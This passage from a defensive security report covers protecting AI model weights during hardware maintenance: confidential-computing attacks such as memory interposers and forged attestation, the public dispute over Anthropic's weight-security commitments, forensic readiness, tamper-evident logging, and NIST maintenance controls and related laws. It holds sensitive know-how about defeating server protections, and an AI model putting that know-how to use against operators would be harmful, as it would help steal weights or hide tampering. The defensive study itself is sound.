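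Hostile software on the host can sometimes defeat the same protections. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that leaves important memory protections switched off at startup. A malicious hypervisor can then read or change a protected machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from an AMD processor's internal caches. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a study in which a malicious host infers data from patterns of memory use. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its programming advice.

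Chipmakers treat this kind of attack as theirs to fix. AMD, for example, gave SKYFALL an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. The remedy is usually an update, which a sealed facility receives late. The operator should therefore add each tested fix to the key service's approved list and then refuse servers with older firmware. If it refuses them too soon, thousands of servers may fail attestation on the same day, so it makes sense to update them in groups and set a deadline.

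### Repairs under these designs

Confidential computing is still worth having in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-protected data centres are harder to attack with an interposer, because somebody has to install it. An attacker who takes over a BMC remotely would still have to break the memory protection, and would have to do so without physical access.

A repair can remove both the physical and the login protections at once. The engineer who opens the case often also receives a temporary BMC password, which may be enough to take control of the server's startup. Operators should have one engineer replace the board without logging in, and a member of staff run the tests without opening the case. An attacker would then need both people, or one of them and a separate software flaw.

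An interposer is also visible to anyone who looks for it. Staff can photograph the memory slots before the visit and again before the case is closed, then have someone who was not at the repair compare the pictures. At five minutes a server, checking eight repairs a day would take 40 minutes. The comparison would not reveal internal changes to a memory module, so replacement modules should come from the site's own randomly chosen stock.

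Some services now also check where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe lists of individual processors known to be in secure buildings, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation should vouch for its own machines. An AI operator can do this easily because it knows which processors it bought. But the list fails if an attacker extracts the attestation key from a server on it, because forged reports will then carry an approved identity. After any unexplained access to a server, the operator should remove its processor from the list and replace it.

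### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

A public dispute about Anthropic was about how much physical access matters. Anthropic runs its models on cloud companies' machines and has made commitments about protecting the weights from theft. A critic argued that it was probably not meeting them. The critic's main premises were that the commitments cover attackers inside the cloud companies as well as outside, and that some of those insiders, including executives who control the data centres, could reach the machines and extract the weights.

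A reply rejected the second premise, arguing that being near a server is different from having access to its data. It cited the "zero operator access" of AWS's Nitro and NCC Group's review, and used AWS as an example of what any competent cloud provider does.

The critic answered that nobody can simply walk up and copy a model, but that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of exploiting it. The critic expected that a mildly sophisticated team with such access to a typical rack running Anthropic's models would succeed in copying one. The critic also cited an Anthropic white paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, and took it as a sign that current ones fall short. This was probably a paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which discusses isolating processors and memory in hardware and attesting the running software.

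The reply leaves the physical question open because a review of Nitro's design does not settle it. A review of AWS also does not show anything about other providers' servers.

The critic's case also has gaps. Nobody has publicly extracted weights from a rack like the ones in dispute. The attacks in the interposer studies targeted particular Intel and AMD protections and also required control of the server's software. "Unlimited" access is far more than a contractor gets in three supervised hours, though an executive who controls the building might be able to arrange such access. Publishing requirements for a better system does not prove that the present one breaks a particular promise.

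The critic has the better argument on the technical point, because the interposer studies show that a brief visit can defeat protections that customers buy to keep cloud staff out. Whether Anthropic has broken a commitment depends instead on whether its policy's wording covers insiders at a hosting company. Anthropic revises the policy, so the answer may differ between versions.

A test could settle much of the technical disagreement. Anthropic or a cloud provider could load a dummy model onto a standard rack and hire an outside team to steal it, first during a three-hour escorted repair and then with no limits. If the team succeeded only without limits, the escort would be effective, and the remaining danger would come from people senior enough to send the escort away.

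## Forensic readiness: keeping evidence before an incident

Vetting, access rules and protected hardware make it harder for an engineer to steal a model or alter a server, but some attempts will still succeed, and some honest repairs will later look suspicious. The operator then has to work out what happened, often weeks after the visit, using only the records that someone decided in advance to keep.

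### Ten steps to take in advance

Tan (2001), in *Forensic Readiness*, set two objectives: to make the evidence from an incident as useful as possible and the investigation as cheap as possible. The international standard ISO/IEC 27043 later defined forensic readiness as being prepared for a digital investigation before an incident occurs (quoted in Latzo, Hantke and colleagues, 2025, *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware*).

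Tan judged a contest in which 13 people examined copies of the disks from a computer that intruders had broken into. The intruders had spent about two hours on it, and the investigators needed 40 hours on average, not counting cleaning and restoring the machine. One computer is a poor guide to how long an investigation would take at a site with 12,500 servers, but Tan's remedy of keeping evidence before an incident still makes sense, because a single lead, such as the time of an alarm, can halve an 80-hour search.

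Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) describes a fuller method for organisations in general. The table adapts each step to an AI compute facility.

| Rowlingson's step | Task at an AI facility |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the situations that need evidence | List them: stolen weights, altered firmware, sabotaged cooling, a dispute with a vendor over damage |
| 2. Identify the sources of evidence | Include doors, cameras, gateways, BMCs, service laptops, cooling controllers and vendors' own records |
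| 3. Decide what to collect | For each situation, name the records that would settle it and what they cost to keep |
| 4. Build the means to collect it lawfully | Buy blank drives and tools for copying firmware chips, and agree in advance what vendors will provide |
| 5. Set rules for storage and handling | Run a separate log store and a locked store for parts, with a signed record of every transfer |
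| 6. Aim monitoring at major incidents | Send an alert when firmware differs from its baseline, a session has no ticket or a log stops |
| 7. Decide when to escalate | Write down which findings take a server out of service and who may halt a training job |
| 8. Train staff | Teach technicians to call security before they restart or repair a suspicious server |
| 9. Document the case | Prepare a timeline in which every conclusion points to a record |
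| 10. Arrange legal review | Have lawyers check the monitoring beforehand, and any accusation before it leaves the building |

The eighth step costs little but is easy to neglect. A technician who finds unfamiliar firmware on a server will naturally reinstall the approved version, which erases the best evidence of what the unfamiliar version did.

### Five questions about a visit

Most investigations of a maintenance visit come down to five questions, and each needs its own records.

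| Question | Useful records | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered? | Badge records, video, the name the manufacturer confirmed | A borrowed card, a face turned away from the camera |
| What did they connect? | Port locks, USB records, records from network switches | A device that reports a false identity, or an interposer in a memory slot |
| What ran? | Session recordings, hashes of the diagnostic tools | Commands typed at a console that bypasses the gateway |
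| What changed? | Firmware measurements, part serial numbers, photographs | A part that somebody altered without changing its serial number |
| What left? | Network records, the register of drives, exit searches | A drive in a pocket |

Tan argues that evidence is stronger when several sources agree, and suggests treating physical security records much like log files. For example, Linux records the maker, model and serial number that a USB drive reports when somebody plugs it in, but a malicious drive can report whatever its designer chose. Video of the engineer's hands and an entry in the register of drives give investigators two independent ways to check the drive's report.

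A hash of the program file proves that the genuine diagnostic tool ran, provided that something other than the program calculated it. A session recording of the engineer typing the tool's name is not enough. Serial numbers and firmware measurements are useful only if they are recorded both before and after the visit.

It is harder to find out whether somebody altered the model itself. Hashes of each saved state will reveal a change made in storage, but not numbers that were already wrong when the server saved them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that defective chips can pass factory tests and then give wrong results without any warning, so a chip fault is always a possible alternative to sabotage. *FALC* (2026), which sorts the evidence that AI systems produce, finds that the difficulty is concentrated in the stages closest to the model and that established methods largely cover the surrounding ones.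 This is encouraging for investigations of maintenance work, because doors, drives and network equipment mostly belong to those surrounding stages.

An organisation may first learn of a break-in from outsiders. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that 52% of victims in its 2025 investigations found the first evidence themselves. Third parties told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%. An AI developer might first learn of a theft when its model appears on someone else's servers, with no indication of which site or visit to examine.

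### What a restart or a repair destroys

A server's memory contains running programs, open network connections and encryption keys, some of which are never written to disk. Most of this memory can survive a restart. Latzo and colleagues built a tool that runs from a computer's startup firmware and copies the memory to another machine after a restart. In their test, restarting a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory overwrote about 25 MB, or 1.2%.

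That result depends on favourable conditions. Some firmware wipes the memory at startup, but the researchers controlled the firmware and could make sure that it did not. They also reset the machine without cutting its power. Replacing a GPU board normally means disconnecting the server from the mains, which erases the memory of both the server and its BMC. On a server with confidential computing, a copy of the memory would be encrypted anyway.

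*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a research agenda from August 2026, recommends collecting the shortest-lived evidence within reach first, even if other evidence would prove more. For a suspicious server, staff would first collect the BMC's open sessions and the server's network connections, then copy the memory, logs and firmware chips. They would leave drives and removable parts until last, because those survive a loss of power.

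An investigator can use the BMC to copy a server's memory without the server's software detecting it. *Peacock* (2026) cites BMCLeech, a tool that does this. This method is a poor choice when the BMC itself may be compromised. Evidence from the start of the boot process is also hard to collect, because most tools need a running operating system. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) describes a significant gap there and offers a framework for filling it.

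In an AI facility, much of this evidence disappears because automated recovery systems isolate and restart failed servers within minutes. This helps training but hinders investigations. The operator can have the system save a snapshot of the running programs, open connections, BMC sessions and firmware hashes before each restart. At 10 MB a snapshot and 80 failures a day, this takes less than a gigabyte of storage a day. The system should not restart a server with unexplained firmware until a person has checked it.

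When staff remove a part or copy a drive, they should start a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the item and when. For a board, they take a photograph, record the serial number, seal the board in a numbered tamper-evident bag and get a signature at each transfer. For a copied drive, they calculate a hash at once, lock the original away and work from a second copy. If the hash still matches a year later, nobody can plausibly claim that an investigator changed the data. A gap in the chain makes it easier for a vendor accused of sabotage to dispute the evidence, even if the evidence is true.

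### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder with administrator rights can edit ordinary logs. Hash chains make such editing detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting hash. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. An auditor who knows the latest hash from before the change can recalculate the chain and see that the result doesn't match.

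*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, explains that an intruder who controls both the log and the checking program can rewrite the hash chain from any point by recalculating the hashes. They can also delete the most recent entries, because a shortened chain is still valid. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, stored where the intruder cannot reach them.

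Getting the hash out is simple even at a sealed facility. A 32-byte hash is 64 characters when printed, so a guard can carry it out on paper or the facility can send it through a data diode. If a copy leaves once a day, an intruder has up to 24 hours to rewrite recent entries undetected. An hourly copy reduces this to one hour.

Hashes reveal a change but cannot restore the deleted text, so the facility also needs a second copy of the log on storage that the server administrators cannot alter. Mandiant advises forwarding logs to a central store immediately and sending an alert if a source unexpectedly stops sending them. The people who run the central store should have no rights on the servers.

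Checking one entry in a long hash chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every later hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, two pairs of records produce two hashes, which together produce a single hash at the top. Changing any record changes the top hash. To prove that one record belongs to the tree, the log supplies one neighbouring hash for each level, and the auditor calculates the rest. A billion records need about 30 levels, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion, so with 32-byte hashes the proof takes about 960 bytes.

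*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, compares the two methods on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log could take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, compared with 3 KB with their tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, enough for 12,500 servers to log about 12,000 events a day each. It could handle six times as many if another machine did the signing.

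Crosby and Wallach's tree can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, but somebody has to ask for the proof. They assume that the log's owner may be dishonest and that at least one auditor is honest, and they stress that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks.

Who holds the outside copies matters most when the operator is under suspicion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that AWS's log service protects its records with hashes, but customers have to trust AWS to run the service, and they can't rely on that trust if AWS is a party to the dispute. A developer that rents machines from an operator should therefore receive the hashes regularly and store them itself.

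An AI facility could also protect visiting engineers by giving each one a signed receipt for the record of the visit. If the operator later rewrote the record to blame the engineer, the engineer could use the receipt to show that it had been changed. Public logs of website certificates issue a similar receipt, a signed timestamp, when they accept an entry. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, if a log later cannot prove that it included the entry, that is evidence that the log has malfunctioned.

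### Events that never reach the log

Tan's warning that "what is not logged is lost" applies to both methods. A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed the entries, but not that they are complete or true. If an engineer plugs a device into an unmonitored port, the log will have no record of it and will still pass verification.

An intruder can also make a machine write false entries, but *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, described a way to protect everything the machine recorded before the intruder took it over. Kelsey later explained that the machine protects each entry with a key, then derives the next key with a calculation that nobody can reverse. An intruder who steals the current key therefore cannot forge older entries. Kelsey added, as quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only if the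 machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

A busy server may lose log entries even without an intruder. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found that existing logging programs lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under heavy load. Their own program, Nitro (not the AWS system of that name), lost almost none. These were stress tests, so an ordinary server should lose far less. But if a program drops an entry before adding it to the chain, an auditor will find no gap, so operators should test their logging on a server running a real training job.

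### A firmware change three weeks after a visit

Suppose a separate chip on each server measures the BMC's firmware every six weeks and after every repair. On 24 March, one server's measurement differs from its baseline. An engineer from the manufacturer had replaced that server's GPU board on 3 March, so staff suspect the visit. They take the server out of service without restarting it, copy the BMC's firmware and assemble the records. The case is invented, but a well-prepared site could have these records.

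| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February, 02:00 | Routine firmware check | BMC firmware matches the baseline |
| 3 March, 13:52 | Doors and video | The engineer and the escort enter the hall |
| 3 March, 14:05 to 14:31 | Gateway | NVDebug collects logs from the BMC; nobody writes firmware |
| 3 March, 14:40 to 16:20 | Rack sensors, video and parts register | The engineer replaces the GPU board; serial numbers match the ticket |
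| 3 March, 17:10 | Firmware check after the repair | BMC firmware matches the baseline |
| 12 March, 01:14 | Out-of-band network | The management station sends 64 MB to the BMC |
| 12 March, 01:20 | BMC log | The BMC restarts |
| 24 March, 02:00 | Routine firmware check | BMC firmware differs from the baseline |

At least five explanations are possible:

- **The engineer changed the firmware during the visit.** The check at 17:10 is strong evidence against this, because the firmware was still correct after the engineer had finished.
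- **The engineer left a way to change it later.** The gateway replaced the BMC's password after the session, and the network records contain no connection to the BMC from anything except the management station.
- **The chip that stores the firmware is faulty.** The copied firmware is identical to an older release from the manufacturer, which random damage would not produce.
- **An intruder used the management station.** Installing an old release is a sensible tactic for an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed.
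- **A member of staff installed the wrong version.** This would leave the same records on the network and in the BMC.

The management station's session recording helps to separate the last two. A ticket from 01:02 records that the BMC had stopped responding. A night-shift administrator, who was badged into the building, logged in with a hardware key at 01:09, then reinstalled the BMC's firmware from an old file in a shared folder and did not update the baseline. A mistake is by far the most likely explanation. Staff should still examine every connection to the BMC between 12 and 24 March, because it was running firmware that may contain known flaws.

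Suppose staff had skipped the check at 17:10, as they easily might at the end of a long repair. The old release would still have arrived on 12 March, but the investigators would also have to ask why the BMC stopped responding that night. Badly written malicious firmware could have crashed it, and the administrator's reinstallation could then have erased the only copy of that firmware. The gateway recorded no firmware write on 3 March, but an engineer with the case open can reprogram a chip directly, and a camera above the aisle might not show it.

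If someone skipped the check, which takes a few minutes, the last good measurement would date from three weeks before the visit. No other record could clear the engineer, so the case would stay open.

### Clocks that disagree

The timeline is reliable only if the clocks agree. An ordinary computer clock might drift by 20 parts per million, which is 1.7 seconds a day or more than ten minutes a year. If the door system in the worked case ran fifteen minutes fast and the gateway was correct, the engineer would appear to enter the hall at 14:07, two minutes after logging in. An investigator might then suspect a stolen password.

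Office computers usually correct their clocks over the network, but cameras and door systems often come from another contractor and may not be connected to the same time source. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Forensic readiness guide* says that both need the same source as the computers. BMCs need it too, since some return to a default date after losing power.

In 2001, Tan recommended recording every time in Greenwich Mean Time and taking the time from GPS satellites, and considered the GPS signal hard to challenge in court. Faking GPS signals has since become much easier. A sealed facility can bring the signal in over a one-way link and compare it with a precise clock inside the building. Staff should also log how far off each device's clock was before correcting it, so that investigators can correct the times in older records.

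### Records that expire before anyone looks

Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage. Logs kept for 90 days would cover the overall median, but in more than half of the espionage cases the record of the first entry would have been deleted before the break-in was discovered.

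A group that wants model weights is likely to behave more like a spy than like an extortionist, who has to announce the crime to get paid. The operator should therefore plan around the longer figure, or an even longer one. Mandiant found an average of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that intruders installed on network appliances. Kutscher says these devices have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software, so investigators find few traces on them. BMCs have much the same limitations. The figures cover only detected break-ins, so the true durations are presumably longer.

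Two years seems a reasonable period for security logs. If each of 12,500 servers produces 100 MB a day, two years of logs fill about 913 TB before compression. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs roughly $220,000 a year. The few months suggested earlier for keeping failed boards from the most sensitive machines look too short, because half of the espionage cases took more than four months to discover. A year would be better if there is space.

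Without logs, an organisation may be unable to prove the extent of a break-in. Mandiant warns that it may then have to assume the worst and disclose it. For an AI developer, that could mean treating a model as stolen because nobody can rule out the theft.

### Too much traffic to record

Guo and Tomlinson call for automatic, real-time logging wherever software handles data, without slowing the machines. But *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, cautions that monitoring methods used on ordinary company networks may not be feasible at the speeds of an AI cluster.

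The network that links the GPUs can carry too much traffic to store in full. If each of 100,000 GPUs has a 400-gigabit link, that is five petabytes a second at full load. The operator can instead keep summaries of which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. These would show that a server had sent terabytes to an unusual destination, but not which data it sent.

Maintenance traffic is much lighter. If 12,500 BMCs each send and receive a kilobyte a second on average, the out-of-band network carries about 1.1 TB a day. An operator could keep a full recording for several months and summaries for longer. A maintenance attack is also most likely to leave traces on this network, so it makes sense to allocate storage to it first.

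### The cost of stopping to look

Preserving evidence can mean taking machines away from a training job. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time complicates containment decisions, and recommends writing response plans in advance for incidents such as stolen weights or sabotaged training.

The cost depends almost entirely on how many machines stop. Suppose an hour on one GPU is worth $2. Setting aside one server with eight GPUs costs $384 a day. Halting all 100,000 GPUs costs $200,000 an hour, nearly as much as storing the logs for a year.

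Between these extremes, an operator might suspect every server that outside engineers repaired in the past three weeks. At eight visits a day, that is 168 servers, or 1.3% of the site, and taking them out of service would cost about $65,000 a day. A site with 10% of its machines in reserve could replace them all and continue training. Staff should remove them together, just after the training job has saved its state, because removing them one at a time would interrupt the job repeatedly.

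If the management station is suspect, the operator can disconnect the out-of-band network first. Training does not normally use that network, so the job can continue while investigators copy the station's memory. Staff can't restart servers remotely while the network is disconnected, but spare machines can replace failed ones for some hours. Halting the job completely makes sense mainly when somebody may be altering the training, because every further hour of it might then be wasted.

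### Firmware that only its maker can read

In the worked case, investigators identified the firmware by matching it to an old release. Without a match, they would have needed to find out what it did. Manufacturers rarely publish the source code, some encrypt the firmware, and a licence may forbid reverse-engineering it. Few operators have people who can reverse-engineer firmware, as NVIDIA's researchers did with AMI's.

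The manufacturer could help investigate, but its engineer may be the suspect, and it has a stake in what the investigation finds. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study of AI in critical infrastructure, gives an example of an incident made harder to handle partly by unclear responsibility between vendors and operators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* identifies a related gap in AI services, where no standard sets out what evidence a provider should disclose.

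An operator that prepares can do a good deal without the manufacturer. When it buys equipment, it can ask for the hash of every firmware release, which is enough to tell a genuine version from an altered one. It can also keep a copy of the firmware from each model of server when it arrives. If investigators do need the manufacturer, they should send it a copy of the firmware and keep the original chip. They should also give a copy to an independent laboratory, if the contract allows the laboratory to examine it.

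### Watching the people who work there

The same records also cover the working lives of many people who have done nothing wrong. Badge times, video and session recordings can be combined to show when a technician takes breaks, who they talk to and how fast they type. A manager could use them to punish slow workers, and staff who expect that will look for ways around the monitoring.

Long retention makes this worse, but the operator does not need to keep everything for two years. Video is the most intrusive record and the largest. A camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces 43 GB a day, so 200 cameras would need more than six petabytes of storage for two years. Keeping only the footage of vendor visits for that long would take about 126 TB, assuming eight three-hour visits a day with four cameras covering each. The operator can delete the rest after a month or two, at the risk of losing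 footage of an intruder who came without a ticket.

A log that exposes every change can still let its operator delete old entries. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree that lets the operator delete entries under a rule agreed in advance, such as removing routine badge records after six months, and then prove to an auditor that nothing else has disappeared.

Tan notes that logs contain sensitive information and can help an attacker, so even read access to them should be restricted. An operator could store names separately from badge and session records, and require two people, one of them from outside the technician's management, to approve linking the two for a named investigation. The system should log each of these searches in the same tamper-evident way, so that technicians can find out whether anyone has looked at their records without a reason.

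## Standards, contracts and law

Many of the precautions described so far need another company's cooperation. For example, the manufacturer has to name its engineer in advance, and a vendor has to hand over its records after an incident. An operator is in a much stronger position if a standard, a contract or a law requires these things than if it has to ask for them as a favour. Suitable maintenance standards already exist and are older than the current generation of AI data centres.

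### The 28 maintenance rules

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security measures, or controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* lists 28 controls and enhancements (optional additions) in the catalogue's maintenance family. FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. NIST last revised the catalogue substantially in August 2025, to improve software updates, and did not change the main maintenance controls (NIST, 2025). Four of these controls cover most of what happens when a visiting engineer replaces a GPU board.

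Controlled maintenance (MA-2) covers the whole job. The operator must approve and monitor the work and give permission before any part leaves the site for repair. NIST suggests recording the date, the work done, who did it, the escort and any parts removed or replaced. Afterwards, the operator must check that every security measure the repair might have affected still works. In the invented case of the BMC with the wrong firmware, this kind of check cleared the engineer.

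The control on tools (MA-3) requires the operator to approve diagnostic equipment and software and to review those approvals periodically. Its enhancements include inspecting tools, scanning the drives they arrive on and monitoring any tool that runs with special privileges. One enhancement requires tools to have the latest updates, which would have given operators a reason to replace the flawed versions of NVDebug before learning of the flaws. Another forbids removing a service laptop that holds the operator's data unless someone explicitly authorises an exception.

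MA-3 excludes maintenance components that are part of the system, such as the monitoring port on a network switch. This exclusion presumably also covers the BMC, which is built into the server. An operator could therefore comply fully with MA-3 without examining the BMC, the most powerful maintenance device in the hall.

NIST's control on remote maintenance (MA-4) covers "nonlocal" work, meaning any maintenance a person carries out through a network, including an internal one. An engineer who stands beside a server but connects a laptop to the out-of-band network is therefore doing nonlocal maintenance, even in a sealed facility. The operator must approve and monitor the session, require a second login factor, keep records and close the connection at the end.

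The enhancements to MA-4 add approval of each session by someone who knows enough to judge it, and a check that the connection has closed. The most demanding one requires either that the engineer's computer have protection comparable to the server's, or that staff remove the faulty component and erase the operator's data from it before the work starts. If staff remove the component, they must also inspect it for malicious software before reconnecting it. The easiest way to meet the first condition is probably to use a laptop that the operator owns and whose software it reinstalls after each job.

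The control on personnel (MA-5) requires the operator to keep a list of authorised people or firms and to appoint supervisors for anyone without the necessary clearance. The supervisors must have both clearance and technical competence, whereas the SL5 draft's escort rule does not require technical competence. For uncleared engineers, an enhancement also requires staff to clear the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its drives before the work begins. This is practical for most of a GPU server, but the firmware chips usually cannot be removed. NIST tells operators to devise other controls for such parts, and a sensible one would be to measure the firmware before and after the visit.

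Two less familiar rules are also useful. One covers cleaners and plant staff who work near the computers without touching them, and requires authorisation for any who go unescorted. The other (MA-7) lets an operator restrict repairs in the field and send critical equipment to a trusted workshop. An AI operator with spare machines could set up such a workshop on its own site. Staff would swap out the whole server and take it there for repair, so the vendor's engineer would never enter the hall where models are running.

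Canada uses nearly the same text. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that information about maintenance staff may be personal and needs protection.

### Choosing from the catalogue

NIST groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a failure could cause. The choice of baseline greatly affects which maintenance rules apply. The moderate and high baselines both include the inspection of tools and drives, according to *MA-3* on CSF Tools, a website that cross-references NIST's catalogue. Only the high baseline and its OT equivalent include the rule on comparable protection for the engineer's computer, according to CSF Tools' *MA-4*.

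Only the OT baselines include the enhancement for logging and reviewing remote sessions. An operator that followed the baselines literally would review a vendor's session on its chillers but might not review one on its servers. NIST's general logging rules still apply to the servers, which narrows the gap, but nobody has to review the logs of the vendor's session specifically.

These details matter because NIST chose the moderate baseline for the computers most like AI clusters. In May, NIST (2026) published the final version of its security overlay for high-performance computing, which adapts the baseline to these systems by adjusting 60 controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. They came mainly from national laboratories, government computing programmes and universities, where many researchers share a machine and slow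 security measures are unpopular.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the high baseline, with adjustments, for AI training sites. This is better than a moderate baseline, which is reasonable for a university cluster but a weak starting point for a building that holds a model a foreign state wants to steal. Operators should also review server sessions, which takes little extra work if their gateway already records them.

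### What the AI documents leave out

Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. None of the six groups of recommendations in their July 2026 draft covers the people who carry out repairs. They fall under a separate effort on buildings, OT and personnel, for which the draft gives no title or date. Public comment on the draft closed on 25 September.

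Because maintenance crosses that boundary, each drafting group may assume the other has covered details such as the link between badge and login. NIST could avoid this by testing both documents against the same few repairs before finalising either.

Guo and Tomlinson count both contractors and autonomous AI agents as insiders. An operator that lets an agent diagnose servers could therefore put the agent on the MA-5 list of authorised maintainers, with a named supervisor, as it would a contractor.

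The SL5 draft has ten families of controls, but none covers maintenance. Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft as a partial overlay on NIST's catalogue, limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. They expect most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply too. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard for cloud services that handle secret information, and should include the maintenance family.

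This is a fair reason for the omission, since a company can write a repair procedure in weeks. But some maintenance decisions also have to come early. A developer usually has the most bargaining power just before it orders thousands of servers, and a support contract signed then may last for years. The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Renegotiating every support contract could easily take longer, so the next draft should include maintenance terms in equipment purchase contracts.

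The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including NIST's catalogue and the international ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of AI training. Its main finding was that the standards were not designed for this purpose. For example, they are written for networks where security equipment can inspect traffic at certain points, but the network between accelerators has no such points. They also don't adequately protect checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, each of which is a portable copy of the model. This leaves developers to treat an AI site like an ordinary data centre or improvise their own rules.

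The same analysis found that many existing control families still apply. Maintenance is probably among those that transfer best, because replacing a GPU board is much like any other server repair. The foundation studied only sites where one company owns the building and trains its own models. This simplifies a first analysis but leaves out landlords and cloud providers, whose contracts cause much of the difficulty.

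### Laws that reach the server hall

Legislators did not write the main binding rules with GPU repairs in mind, and each reaches only part of the problem.

| Rule | Who must comply | Duties relevant to maintenance | Time to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure protection standards for the North American power grid | Owners and operators of important grid equipment | Know which vendors are connected remotely and be able to disconnect them | One hour for a confirmed attack |
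| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Data centre and cloud providers, among many others | Manage risks from suppliers, staff and access | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, as introduced in November 2025) | Data centres of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner | Take proportionate measures to manage security risks | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full one |
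| SB 53 (California) | Large developers of frontier AI models | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier AI models | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours |

The grid standards are the most specific about maintenance. They require a grid company to have a plan for its vendors to notify it when one of their staff should lose access. Since April 2026, rules on vendors' remote access have also applied to less critical grid sites. The standards do not cover a data centre that only buys electricity, but they might cover one with its own large power station on the grid. Any AI operator can copy the basic idea of a screen that shows every open vendor session, with a button to end each one.

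Under the grid standards, a company is not responsible for the wording of its vendor contracts or for whether a vendor keeps its promises. Regulators can check that the company has a plan, but the plan may depend on a vendor that never agreed to it.

Of these laws, a 2024 EU regulation under NIS2 comes closest to providing a template for a maintenance contract. It lists what data centre and cloud providers should put in supplier contracts where appropriate, including background checks, prompt notice of incidents, audit rights and conditions on subcontracting.

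But the preamble to NIS2 excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains only its own models in its own building might therefore avoid the data centre duties that a landlord would have in an identical building. The UK bill, as introduced, would cover large sites of this kind. At one kilowatt per chip, 100,000 GPUs draw 100 MW, ten times the bill's threshold for data centres that serve only their owner.

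California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses model weights most directly. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and to do what they describe. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it makes published promises enforceable, so the disputed wording of Anthropic's commitments could have legal consequences. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

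SB 53 treats the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. That clause would not require a report if a spy copied a model and kept quiet about it, although this is the most likely form of theft by a foreign state.

The penalty is also small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. Halting a site with 100,000 GPUs for five hours costs the same amount, at the earlier estimate of $200,000 an hour. A developer that cared only about money might risk the fine rather than stop training to investigate. NIS2 requires member states to set the maximum fine for the most important companies at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which would be much harder to ignore.

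Voluntary standards can also become binding through government purchasing. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contracts already require suppliers to follow earlier NIST documents, and that they could come to require the July draft too. Wiley Rein sells help with such matters, but NIST has in fact written a shorter set of requirements for contracts with companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. CSF Tools' *03.07* shows that these requirements cover maintenance tools, remote sessions and maintenance staff. They don't apply to an AI facility with only commercial customers, but could if it accepted one government contract.

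### What the contracts have to settle

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud provider, which leases the data hall from a landlord. The landlord hires a cooling firm, which hires a subcontractor. The developer owns the model but has a contract only with the cloud provider. In many legal systems, the developer could not enforce the subcontractor's promises unless the contracts in between gave it that right.

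**Screening.** The contracts need to state who checks each worker, against what standard, and who pays. Thiergart and colleagues would give outside hardware developers the same sensitivity levels as employees, and an operator could extend this to repair engineers. If a listed engineer leaves the company, the vendor should tell the operator the same day. The operator needs only the result of the check and has no reason to collect the engineer's full history, which it would then have to protect.

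**Flow-down** means repeating the main contract's security terms in every subcontract. Thiergart and colleagues also want checks on suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth or fifth company in the chain. The operator can discourage contractors from hiding subcontractors, as allegedly happened at Daejeon, by paying only for hours worked by people on the approved list. It could also ban subcontracting inside the server hall without written consent, and guards can enforce that ban at the door.

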